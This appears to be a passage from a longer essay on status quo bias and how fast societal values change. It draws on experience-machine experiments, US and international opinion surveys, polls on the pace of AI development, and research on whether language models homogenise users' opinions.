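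Sometimes the status quo is the default, meaning what happens when nobody acts. Xiao and colleagues report that 75% of drivers in Pennsylvania kept full rights to sue after an accident when these were the default and giving some up lowered the premium. In New Jersey, where limited rights were the default, only 20% paid more for full rights. If this attachment to defaults extends to value drift, it favours letting values change at whatever speed they would without intervention. People would then accept an acceleration that was already under way, whereas attachment to the present speed would lead them to resist it.

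The way a change is described also affects how people judge it. Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die, although the outcome is the same. People may likewise be more hostile to value change if they hear that their grandchildren will "lose" today's values than if they hear that their grandchildren will gain new ones. A fair question about the speed of value change should mention both the loss and the gain.

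### The experience machine in reverse

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, they would not know that the experiences came from a machine. Most people refuse to enter, and many philosophers have concluded that we care about contact with reality as well as pleasure. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

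The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should say yes.

De Brigard's students often chose to stay in the machine. He gave different groups of about 24 students different accounts of the life waiting outside. When that life was a prisoner's in a maximum-security jail, only 3 of 24 chose it, which is easy to explain without bias because prison is unpleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports this 13% without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. In a fairer version, students learned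 only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay. That is far more than the 16% who would enter the machine in Weijers's test, though De Brigard never asked his own students Nozick's original question.

Weijers then tried to measure how much of the difference comes from the status quo. He changed Nozick's story in stages and gave each version to a different group of students. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports how much each change affected their answers.

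| Change to the story | Rise in support for the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Saying that the stranger has already spent half of life in the machine | 12 points |

By the end, 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. Only the last step changes which life is the existing one, so the status quo may account for 12 of the 40 points. Weijers also meant the choice for a stranger to reduce the bias, because people are less attached to a stranger's present life. Even if both steps count as evidence of status quo bias, 16 points came from people's doubts about the story. Questions about future values are likely to raise similar doubts, because someone who reads that people in 2150 will be content with values we would find strange may not believe it.

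Other researchers think that personal ties explain much of the effect. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that a person who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know, which is a good reason to stay. Weijers followed this up with two groups of Americans recruited online. In one group of 140, 42% thought it best to enter the machine. In the other group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% did. In that scenario, they would never really meet those people again whether or not they entered, so they had less reason to stay in reality.

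This has a parallel in value drift. A person may dread new values mainly because they expect to be left alone with the old ones, and may mind much less if friends and family change at the same pace. This concern about drifting apart is a reason to prefer that a whole community change together, but not a reason to prefer any particular speed.

The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports that Guido Löhr tested philosophers and laypeople in 2018 on several versions of Nozick's experience machine story. Philosophers contradicted themselves only slightly less often than laypeople and ignored the story's assumptions about as often. So the philosophers who have argued longest about value drift may be no better protected from bias than their readers. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks status quo bias may explain why people refuse the machine, but also mentions risk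 aversion, which is not always a mistake.

Swapping the status quo and the alternative works for the experience machine because readers can keep their own standard while they imagine either life. It works less well for questions about which values to hold. People could imagine waking up in a society with very different values and being offered a return to today's values, but their answer would depend on whether they imagined holding the new values themselves. An experiment on the speed of value change can avoid this problem if participants judge every speed by their present values.

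### Judging old values and expecting new ones

The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall have studied two tendencies that could contribute to status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues describe them as assumptions, often made without thinking, that existing things are good and that long-standing things are good. In one experiment, Crandall, Eidelman and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to support torturing terrorism suspects if they read that it was a long-standing practice, even though the description gave no other argument for it.

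A practice's age can be legitimate evidence in its favor, as Hanson argues about the customs of peasant cultures. But it is hard to see how age makes torture more acceptable, since a cruel practice can survive for centuries. The result suggests that some people are confident in inherited values merely because they inherited them.

Like Cohen's conservatism, these tendencies favour slower change or a freeze, unless people see the present speed of change as established, for example because they believe values have always changed at about this speed. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the present speed is centuries old and others that it is recent.

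New technology sets off similar reactions. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, notes that critics in the 1800s accused novels of corrupting young people and housewives, that people began to speak of "television addiction" in the 1940s, and that people now worry about smartphones. The study Wu tried to replicate examines status quo bias as a possible cause of such panics. The history fits that explanation, since each generation worries about the new medium of its time and accepts the older ones. But people also learn to live with a medium over time, and some of the worries may have been right. We would need to know whether people would also welcome less of the old media, because someone who would ban both novels and smartphones isn't defending the status quo.

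In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some people how much their values had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected their values to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. Thirty-year-olds, for example, expected their values to change less by forty than forty-year-olds said theirs had changed since thirty. The pattern was the same for personality and preferences.

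One weakness is that the comparison relies on memory. Forty-year-olds may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have grown, in which case the thirty-year-olds' forecasts could be accurate. The two groups also belong to different generations. A better test would measure the same people's values twice, ten years apart, and compare the change with their original forecasts.

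If the illusion is real, people who approve of the present speed of value change may be underestimating it. Suppose someone thinks people revise a twentieth of their values in a decade, and is happy with that, when the true figure is a tenth. They would say they want the present speed, but they would actually want change half as fast. Once they learned the true figure, they would ask for a slowdown and pass the reversal test. Their mistake would be about how fast values change, and would not come from status quo bias. However, the illusion concerns people's own values, and someone could underestimate their own changes while judging society's correctly, since much of a society's change comes from new generations.

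In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people also expect others to come to share their views over time. But if a country is evenly split on a question and each side expects to have 60% of the population within twenty years, at least one side is wrong.

This could explain why some people accept ordinary value drift but oppose both a freeze and AI. A freeze would stop their neighbours from coming round to their views, and they may not expect an AI to come round at all. Their preference then depends on a forecast of which way opinion will move, which could be wrong but need not come from status quo bias. The forecast also gives them a reason to want ordinary value change to speed up a little, so if they reject that, they need some other reason. A researcher could test how much the forecast matters by telling people that opinion is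 as likely to move away from their views as towards them, then asking again whether they are content with the present speed of change.

### An experiment on speed

None of these experiments varies how fast values change and then asks people to judge that speed. One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's other questions could be adapted to do so. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all read the same facts about how much water each side needed, but different groups read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. The group that read the lowest figure gave the town 153,000 on average, and the group that read the highest gave it 200,000. Raising the status quo thus raised the average choice by nearly a quarter as much. About sixty students per version were enough to show this effect.

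An experiment on value change could use an invented country, so that researchers would not have to mislead participants about their own country. One group would read that 5 in every 100 adults there had changed their minds on a typical moral question over the past twenty years. Other groups would read 10 or 20, and one group would get no figure. Everyone would read the same account of what the country gains and loses from moral change, then choose how many in every 100, from 0 to 40, it would be best to have change their minds over the next twenty years. If people responded as they did to the water question, the group that read 20 would choose a number about 3.5 higher, on average, than the group that read 5.

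Such a difference would not by itself prove bias. People often stay close to any number they have just seen, so another group should read the same figure as a fact about a neighbouring country. If 20 raises their answers just as much when it describes the neighbour, the effect isn't due to its being the status quo. Participants might also suspect that the country has its present speed for a good reason, or that a change would disrupt its schools and courts. To address this, the story could say that the speed came about by accident a few years ago and that institutions could easily adjust to another one. The changes of mind should go towards the participant's own views as often as away from them, so that their direction doesn't affect the result.

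The researchers could then give each group the reversal test by asking whether a speed 10% faster, or 10% slower, would be worse than the country's present one. If most people in every group said both would be worse, the groups would be unlikely to all be right, because the country's needs are the same in every version and one curve would need peaks at 5, 10 and 20. If those who read 5 wanted faster change, those who read 20 wanted slower change, and both groups chose about the same figure, then their view of the best speed would not depend on the present speed.

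## Surveys and measurements of value change

An experimenter can choose how fast values change in an invented country, but in real countries researchers have to measure the speed and pollsters have to ask people whether they want values to change faster or slower. Many measurements exist, but few polls offer both options.

### How far opinions move in fourteen years

The World Values Survey put a standard questionnaire to national samples in almost 120 societies, in seven waves between 1981 and 2020. The US General Social Survey has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Max Ghenis, 2026) compares the answers to sixteen General Social Survey questions in 2010 and 2024. The answers to some questions changed a lot, while others hardly changed.

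| Share of Americans who | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Would legalize marijuana | 48% | 68% |
| Would allow abortion for any reason | 44% | 60% |
| See nothing wrong with premarital sex | 53% | 65% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | 40% |
| Say that people can be trusted | 33% | 25% |
| Reject the idea that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | 82% |
| Call themselves liberal | 29% | 29% |

Across all sixteen questions, the average change was about 9 points in fourteen years, or two-thirds of a point a year. That probably overstates the usual speed, because Ghenis picked questions whose answers had changed in the past. The speed also varied widely between questions, so someone who says that American values are changing too fast could mean very different speeds, depending on whether they are thinking of marijuana or of women in politics.

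The share of people who hold a view can also stay the same while many people change their minds. If 20 people in every 100 give up a view and another 20 adopt it, a survey that samples new people each time will show no change.

The measured speed of value change also depends on the interval used. In 2018, 57% of Americans said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all. The figure was 62% in 2021, 61% in 2022 and 55% in 2024. The net change over the six years was a fall of 2 points, or a third of a point a year. Adding up the rises and falls between surveys gives 12 points, or 2 points a year. Someone who worries about where values end up should look at the net change, but the total movement matters more to a person who dislikes upheaval.

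### New generations and changed minds

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because young people hold different values from the older people they replace. Much World Values Survey research follows the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who emphasized generational replacement. In his theory, people who grow up in material security care more about autonomy and tolerance and less about order, and they largely keep those priorities as they age, so a society's values change about as slowly as its generations replace one another.

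The American figures on same-sex relations suggest that people changing their minds can matter more than younger adults replacing older ones. In 2021, 79% of adults under 30 saw nothing wrong with such relations, compared with 53% of those aged 65 and over. If adult life lasts about sixty years, newcomers replace roughly one adult in sixty each year, which would raise the national share by about 0.4 points a year given this 26-point gap. The share rose from 42% in 2010 to 62% in 2021, or 1.8 points a year. By this rough calculation, which is not one of Ghenis's, replacement produced about a quarter of the rise. The average rise since 1973, when the share was 11%, was slower, and replacement could account for about two-fifths of it if the age gap was always this wide.

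This bears on the worry that longer lives would slow moral change. If adult life lasted twice as long, generations would replace one another half as fast. On these figures, approval of same-sex relations would have risen between an eighth and a fifth more slowly. Change would slow more for attitudes that adults rarely revise.

### A forecast that went wrong

Ghenis tested whether language models can predict how values will change, since developers might then align AI with people's future values as well as their present ones. In the cleanest test, he asked GPT-4o to predict the results of the 2024 survey. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the interviews began in April 2024, so the results couldn't have been in that data. Ghenis told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021, gave it the share of people who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations in selected years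 from 1973 to 2021, and asked for the next figure.

GPT-4o predicted 69% and was 90% confident that the figure would be between 66% and 72%. The survey found that approval had fallen to 54.7%, its first decline in over thirty years.

The fall in approval can't have come from generational replacement, which would have raised approval by about one percentage point over the three years. Approval fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group, with equal drops among people under 30 and those aged 45 to 64. It fell by 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents.

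Ghenis suspects that much of the fall is noise, because an election year had politicized the subject and the survey had moved from interviews in people's homes to questionnaires that most people fill in online, where they may be franker. The change of method explains only part of the fall. By Ghenis's account, the survey used the same mainly online method in 2022 and 2024, and approval still dropped by 6 points. Some other attitudes also changed direction between those years. The share who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex fell from 69% to 65%, and the share who thought the country spent too little on racial issues fell from 56% to 51%, but support for abortion for any reason rose slightly, from 59% to 60%.

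An older model did better over a longer period. Given data up to 2010, it predicted the 2024 answers to all sixteen questions with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. It got the direction right on at least fourteen, though its training data may have included some of the later figures. It tended to underestimate the change. So trends in values are partly predictable, which is evidence against a pure random walk, but a trend that has lasted for decades can reverse within three years.

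The reversal also helps distinguish objections to the speed of change from objections to its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, approval of same-sex relations fell by 3 points a year, faster than it had risen in the decade before 2021. A conservative who had complained only about speed should have found this fall worse than the earlier rise, so one who was relieved by it had been objecting to the direction.

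### Who says that values change too fast

The best poll on this question covers a single issue. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Complex Views on Gender Identity and Transgender Issues* reports a May 2022 survey of 10,188 adults. In it, 43% said views on transgender people were changing too quickly, 26% said not quickly enough and 28% said the pace was about right.

People who answer "too quick" or "not quick enough" want the pace to change, so they pass the reversal test. Together they make up 69% of the sample. Of the 28% who chose the middle answer, only those who would reject both a slightly faster and a slightly slower pace would have to justify their preference for the current one. Some may have chosen the middle answer because they don't much care.

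These people could have passed the test without judging speed. In the same survey, 38% said society had gone too far in accepting transgender people and 36% said it had not gone far enough. Young people were the most likely to want more acceptance and also the most likely to want faster change. On one measure, opinion had moved away from acceptance, with the share who said that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman rising from 54% in 2017 to 60% in 2022. Many of those who found the pace too quick may have been thinking more of schools, laws and the news than of their neighbours' opinions.

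King's College London's *The UK's changing 'culture wars'* (2025) found that 50% of 4,027 people agreed that the country's culture was changing too fast, up from 35% in 2020. Agreement was 65% among people aged 55 and over and 32% among those under 35. The question had no option for "too slowly", so the 21% who disagreed may have liked the pace or wanted faster change.

In the British survey, 48% of people also said they would like their country to be the way it used to be, up from 28%. These people want to go back, not just slow change down, so they can't be favouring present values because those values are present. They may favour the past merely because it is familiar, but that is a different mistake from status quo bias, and the reversal test isn't designed to detect it.

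British opinion on one part of this culture also changed quickly. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of Britons who thought transgender rights had gone too far rose from 17% to 39%, more than 4 points a year. Probably few of the people who say change is too fast were thinking of this shift.

A longer series of polls asks Americans whether science makes our way of life change too fast. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) reports that 53% agreed in 1979, 33% in 2004 and 51% in 2016. If these answers tracked the real pace of change, life would have been changing more slowly in 2004, when the internet was spreading through homes and offices, than in 1979. Part of the pattern may come from a change of survey, since agreement jumped from 33% to 44% between 2004 and 2006, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics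 lists a different survey organisation for each year. But the later rise, to an average of 50% from 2014 to 2022, happened within one survey. Wording also matters, since Pew Research Center's *A third of Americans say developments in science are changing our way* (2023) put the share who answered "too quickly" much lower.

One World Values Survey question comes closer to offering a freeze. Respondents choose between changing society radically by revolutionary action, improving it gradually by reforms, and defending it against all subversive forces. In the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, *Basic kinds of attitudes concerning society (Q42)* lists the American answers along with those of other countries in the latest wave. VoxDash's *Modes of societal change* gives the combined answers from the 1990s.

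| Where | Radical change | Gradual reform | Defend society as it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 70% | 15% | IHSN |
| China | 11% | 82% | 6% | IHSN |
| Chile | 15% | 67% | 14% | IHSN |
| Iraq | 20% | 66% | 14% | IHSN |
| All countries surveyed, 1990s | 10% | 74% | 16% | VoxDash |

Large majorities in four very different countries reject both a freeze and a revolution. A very wide range of speeds lies between those extremes, so this result doesn't show a worldwide attachment to the present pace and is no evidence of bias. The wording also favours the middle answer, because only in that answer is society "improved". And the question is about how people organize society, which can change while their values stay the same.

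### Polls on the pace of AI

Americans agree much more about the pace of AI development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

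Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "about right" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The two polls agree almost exactly on "too quickly", but fewer people chose "about right" in the Pew poll, the only one to report a "not sure" answer. Some people who call the pace about right may have no opinion, so polls without a "not sure" option could overstate how common attachment to the present pace is.

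The 64% pass the reversal test for AI because they want it to develop more slowly, but they were not asked about values. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their job, or because they expect to lose control of a dangerous machine, and still be happy for moral opinion to change at any pace. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.

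The polls also give some evidence against Hanson's view that fear of AI is largely a fear of changed descendants. If he were right, people who dislike changes in values should be the most worried about AI. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. In Pew's 2022 survey, 66% of Republicans said society had gone too far in accepting transgender people, while 59% of Democrats said it had not gone far enough. So the party that was more uneasy about a recent change in values was less uneasy about AI. Party loyalty may explain some of this, since Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Asking the same people both questions would be a better test.

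### Complaints about moral decline

Complaints about moral decline may be weak evidence of how fast values are changing if people have complained in much the same way in every decade. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morals had got worse, and the share who said so did not change detectably over time. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

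Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for a real decline. They found 107 questions about present behaviour that researchers had asked again at least ten years later, such as whether people had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. About 4.5 million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers.

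In a further study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.27 for people in 2021, 4.96 for people in the year the participant turned 20, 5.13 for people in the year the participant was born, and 5.14 for people twenty years before that. Participants therefore thought the decline had begun around when they were born, whatever their age. Transparent Replications' *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) repeated this study and confirmed all its main findings.

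People born in 1950 and people born in 1990 give different dates for the start of moral decline, so they can't both be right. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. The present then looks worse than the remembered past, even if nothing has changed. People influenced in this way would want values to change more slowly, whatever the current speed. They would therefore always pass the reversal test, even though their judgment was based on distorted memory.

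The blog post *Bad to worse?* (2026) disputes the claim that complaints have stayed level. The 177 results come from more than 70 questions, some about helping neighbours and others about crime. A change in the mix of questions could hide a trend. When pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how satisfied they were with the country's moral and ethical direction, satisfaction clearly declined. Another repeated question, on whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. So complaints may rise and fall, but that doesn't show that they follow the real speed of change.

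Mastroianni and Gilbert's findings are also only indirect evidence about value drift, because they mostly studied everyday decency. People can be as kind as their grandparents while holding very different views on sex, religion or authority. The study also found exceptions to the perceived decline, with 59% of Americans saying that the treatment of African Americans had improved and 50% saying the same about the treatment of gay people. Values did change in both areas, and many people noticed and approved. A person who complains of moral decline may therefore not object to changes in values at all.

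### What language models do to opinions

People who expect AI to change values disagree about whether it will speed the change up or stop it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that language models could freeze opinion through a loop:

1. People form beliefs and reveal them in conversations with a model.
2. Developers train the model on what people say, so it absorbs those beliefs.
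3. The model repeats the beliefs to its users, who take them for independent evidence.
4. The users grow more confident, and the model learns from them again.

In the mathematical version, a group of people tries to estimate some quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the same AI adviser. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If nλ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, each exchange between the people and the AI amplifies what people already think, and the group ends up certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the group arrives at the true value.

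The result depends on people never realising that the AI's advice contains their own opinions. It also assumes that they never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a billion users wouldn't automatically meet the condition.

The researchers next ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people who consulted an authority for 200 rounds. The same model played the authority, whose only information came from those 100 people. On all four topics, which came from a debating forum, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring, the average began near the middle of the scale, at 0.5, and ended at about 0.9. If real societies behaved this way, someone who fears both rapid change and a freeze in opinion would see rapid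 change followed by a freeze. But a language model told to trust an authority is a poor substitute for a person with friends, interests and experience of the authority's mistakes.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations between 167,062 people and two versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used the weaker GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, the new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two.

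Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence is also more about topics than values, since a user who asks about abortion one month and taxes the next need not have changed their mind about either. Variety is also a different measure from the speed of change. If half a population moved from 0 to 0.5 on some scale and the other half moved from 1 to 0.5, variety would vanish and everyone would have changed, but the average would stay the same.

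Experiments on persuasion measure opinions more directly. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which models influenced people who used them to write, search or converse, and others in which the opinions of groups of users became less varied. They warn that much of this work took place in artificial settings, and that influence need not be harmful or permanent. Research on recommendation algorithms is another reason for caution, because some trials found that the algorithms trap people in echo chambers, others found that they don't, and reviews of the field have not settled the matter.

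Persuasion by AI would slow a trend in values if models repeated last year's majority opinion, and speed it up if they favoured the newer view. Even a small effect could matter, because the answers Ghenis studied moved by only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. A model that persuaded one extra person in 100 each year would more than double that rate. An experiment that compared the opinions of users and non-users after a year would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect so small a difference reliably, although fewer would be enough if researchers questioned the same people before and after. Qiu and colleagues propose trials in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. Such trials could show whether AI is speeding up value change, but only if they ran for a long time.

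AI could also change values by making people richer. In 2024, 43% of Americans in the poorest quarter saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 67% in the richest quarter. Ghenis thinks this gap hints at how opinion might shift if AI made everyone prosperous, but accepts that education or city life may explain it. Even if income explained the whole gap, giving everyone the views of the richest quarter would raise the national figure by only 12 points, from 55% to 67%. Approval rose by more than that between 2010 and 2021 without AI's influence.

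### Polls that could detect bias

Pollsters could learn much more about status quo bias by asking about several speeds of change at once. They could tell Americans that over fourteen years, support for legal marijuana rose by 20 points, support for abortion for any reason by 16, and acceptance of women in politics by 3, then ask whether each change was too fast, too slow or about right. Many people would answer according to whether they liked the change. But someone who called all three speeds about right, and would not have wanted any of them even slightly different, would be claiming that three very different speeds all happened to be best. They might have a good reason in each case, such as that acceptance of women in politics had little room left to rise.

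The World Values Survey would allow a similar comparison between countries. If most people in both fast-changing and slow-changing countries said their own country's pace of value change was about right, they might all have status quo bias, or they might have adjusted to the pace they knew, like the Californians who had learned to live with power cuts.

In either case, the pollsters would have to ask respondents for their reasons, because a person who ticks "about right" hasn't had the chance to give any.
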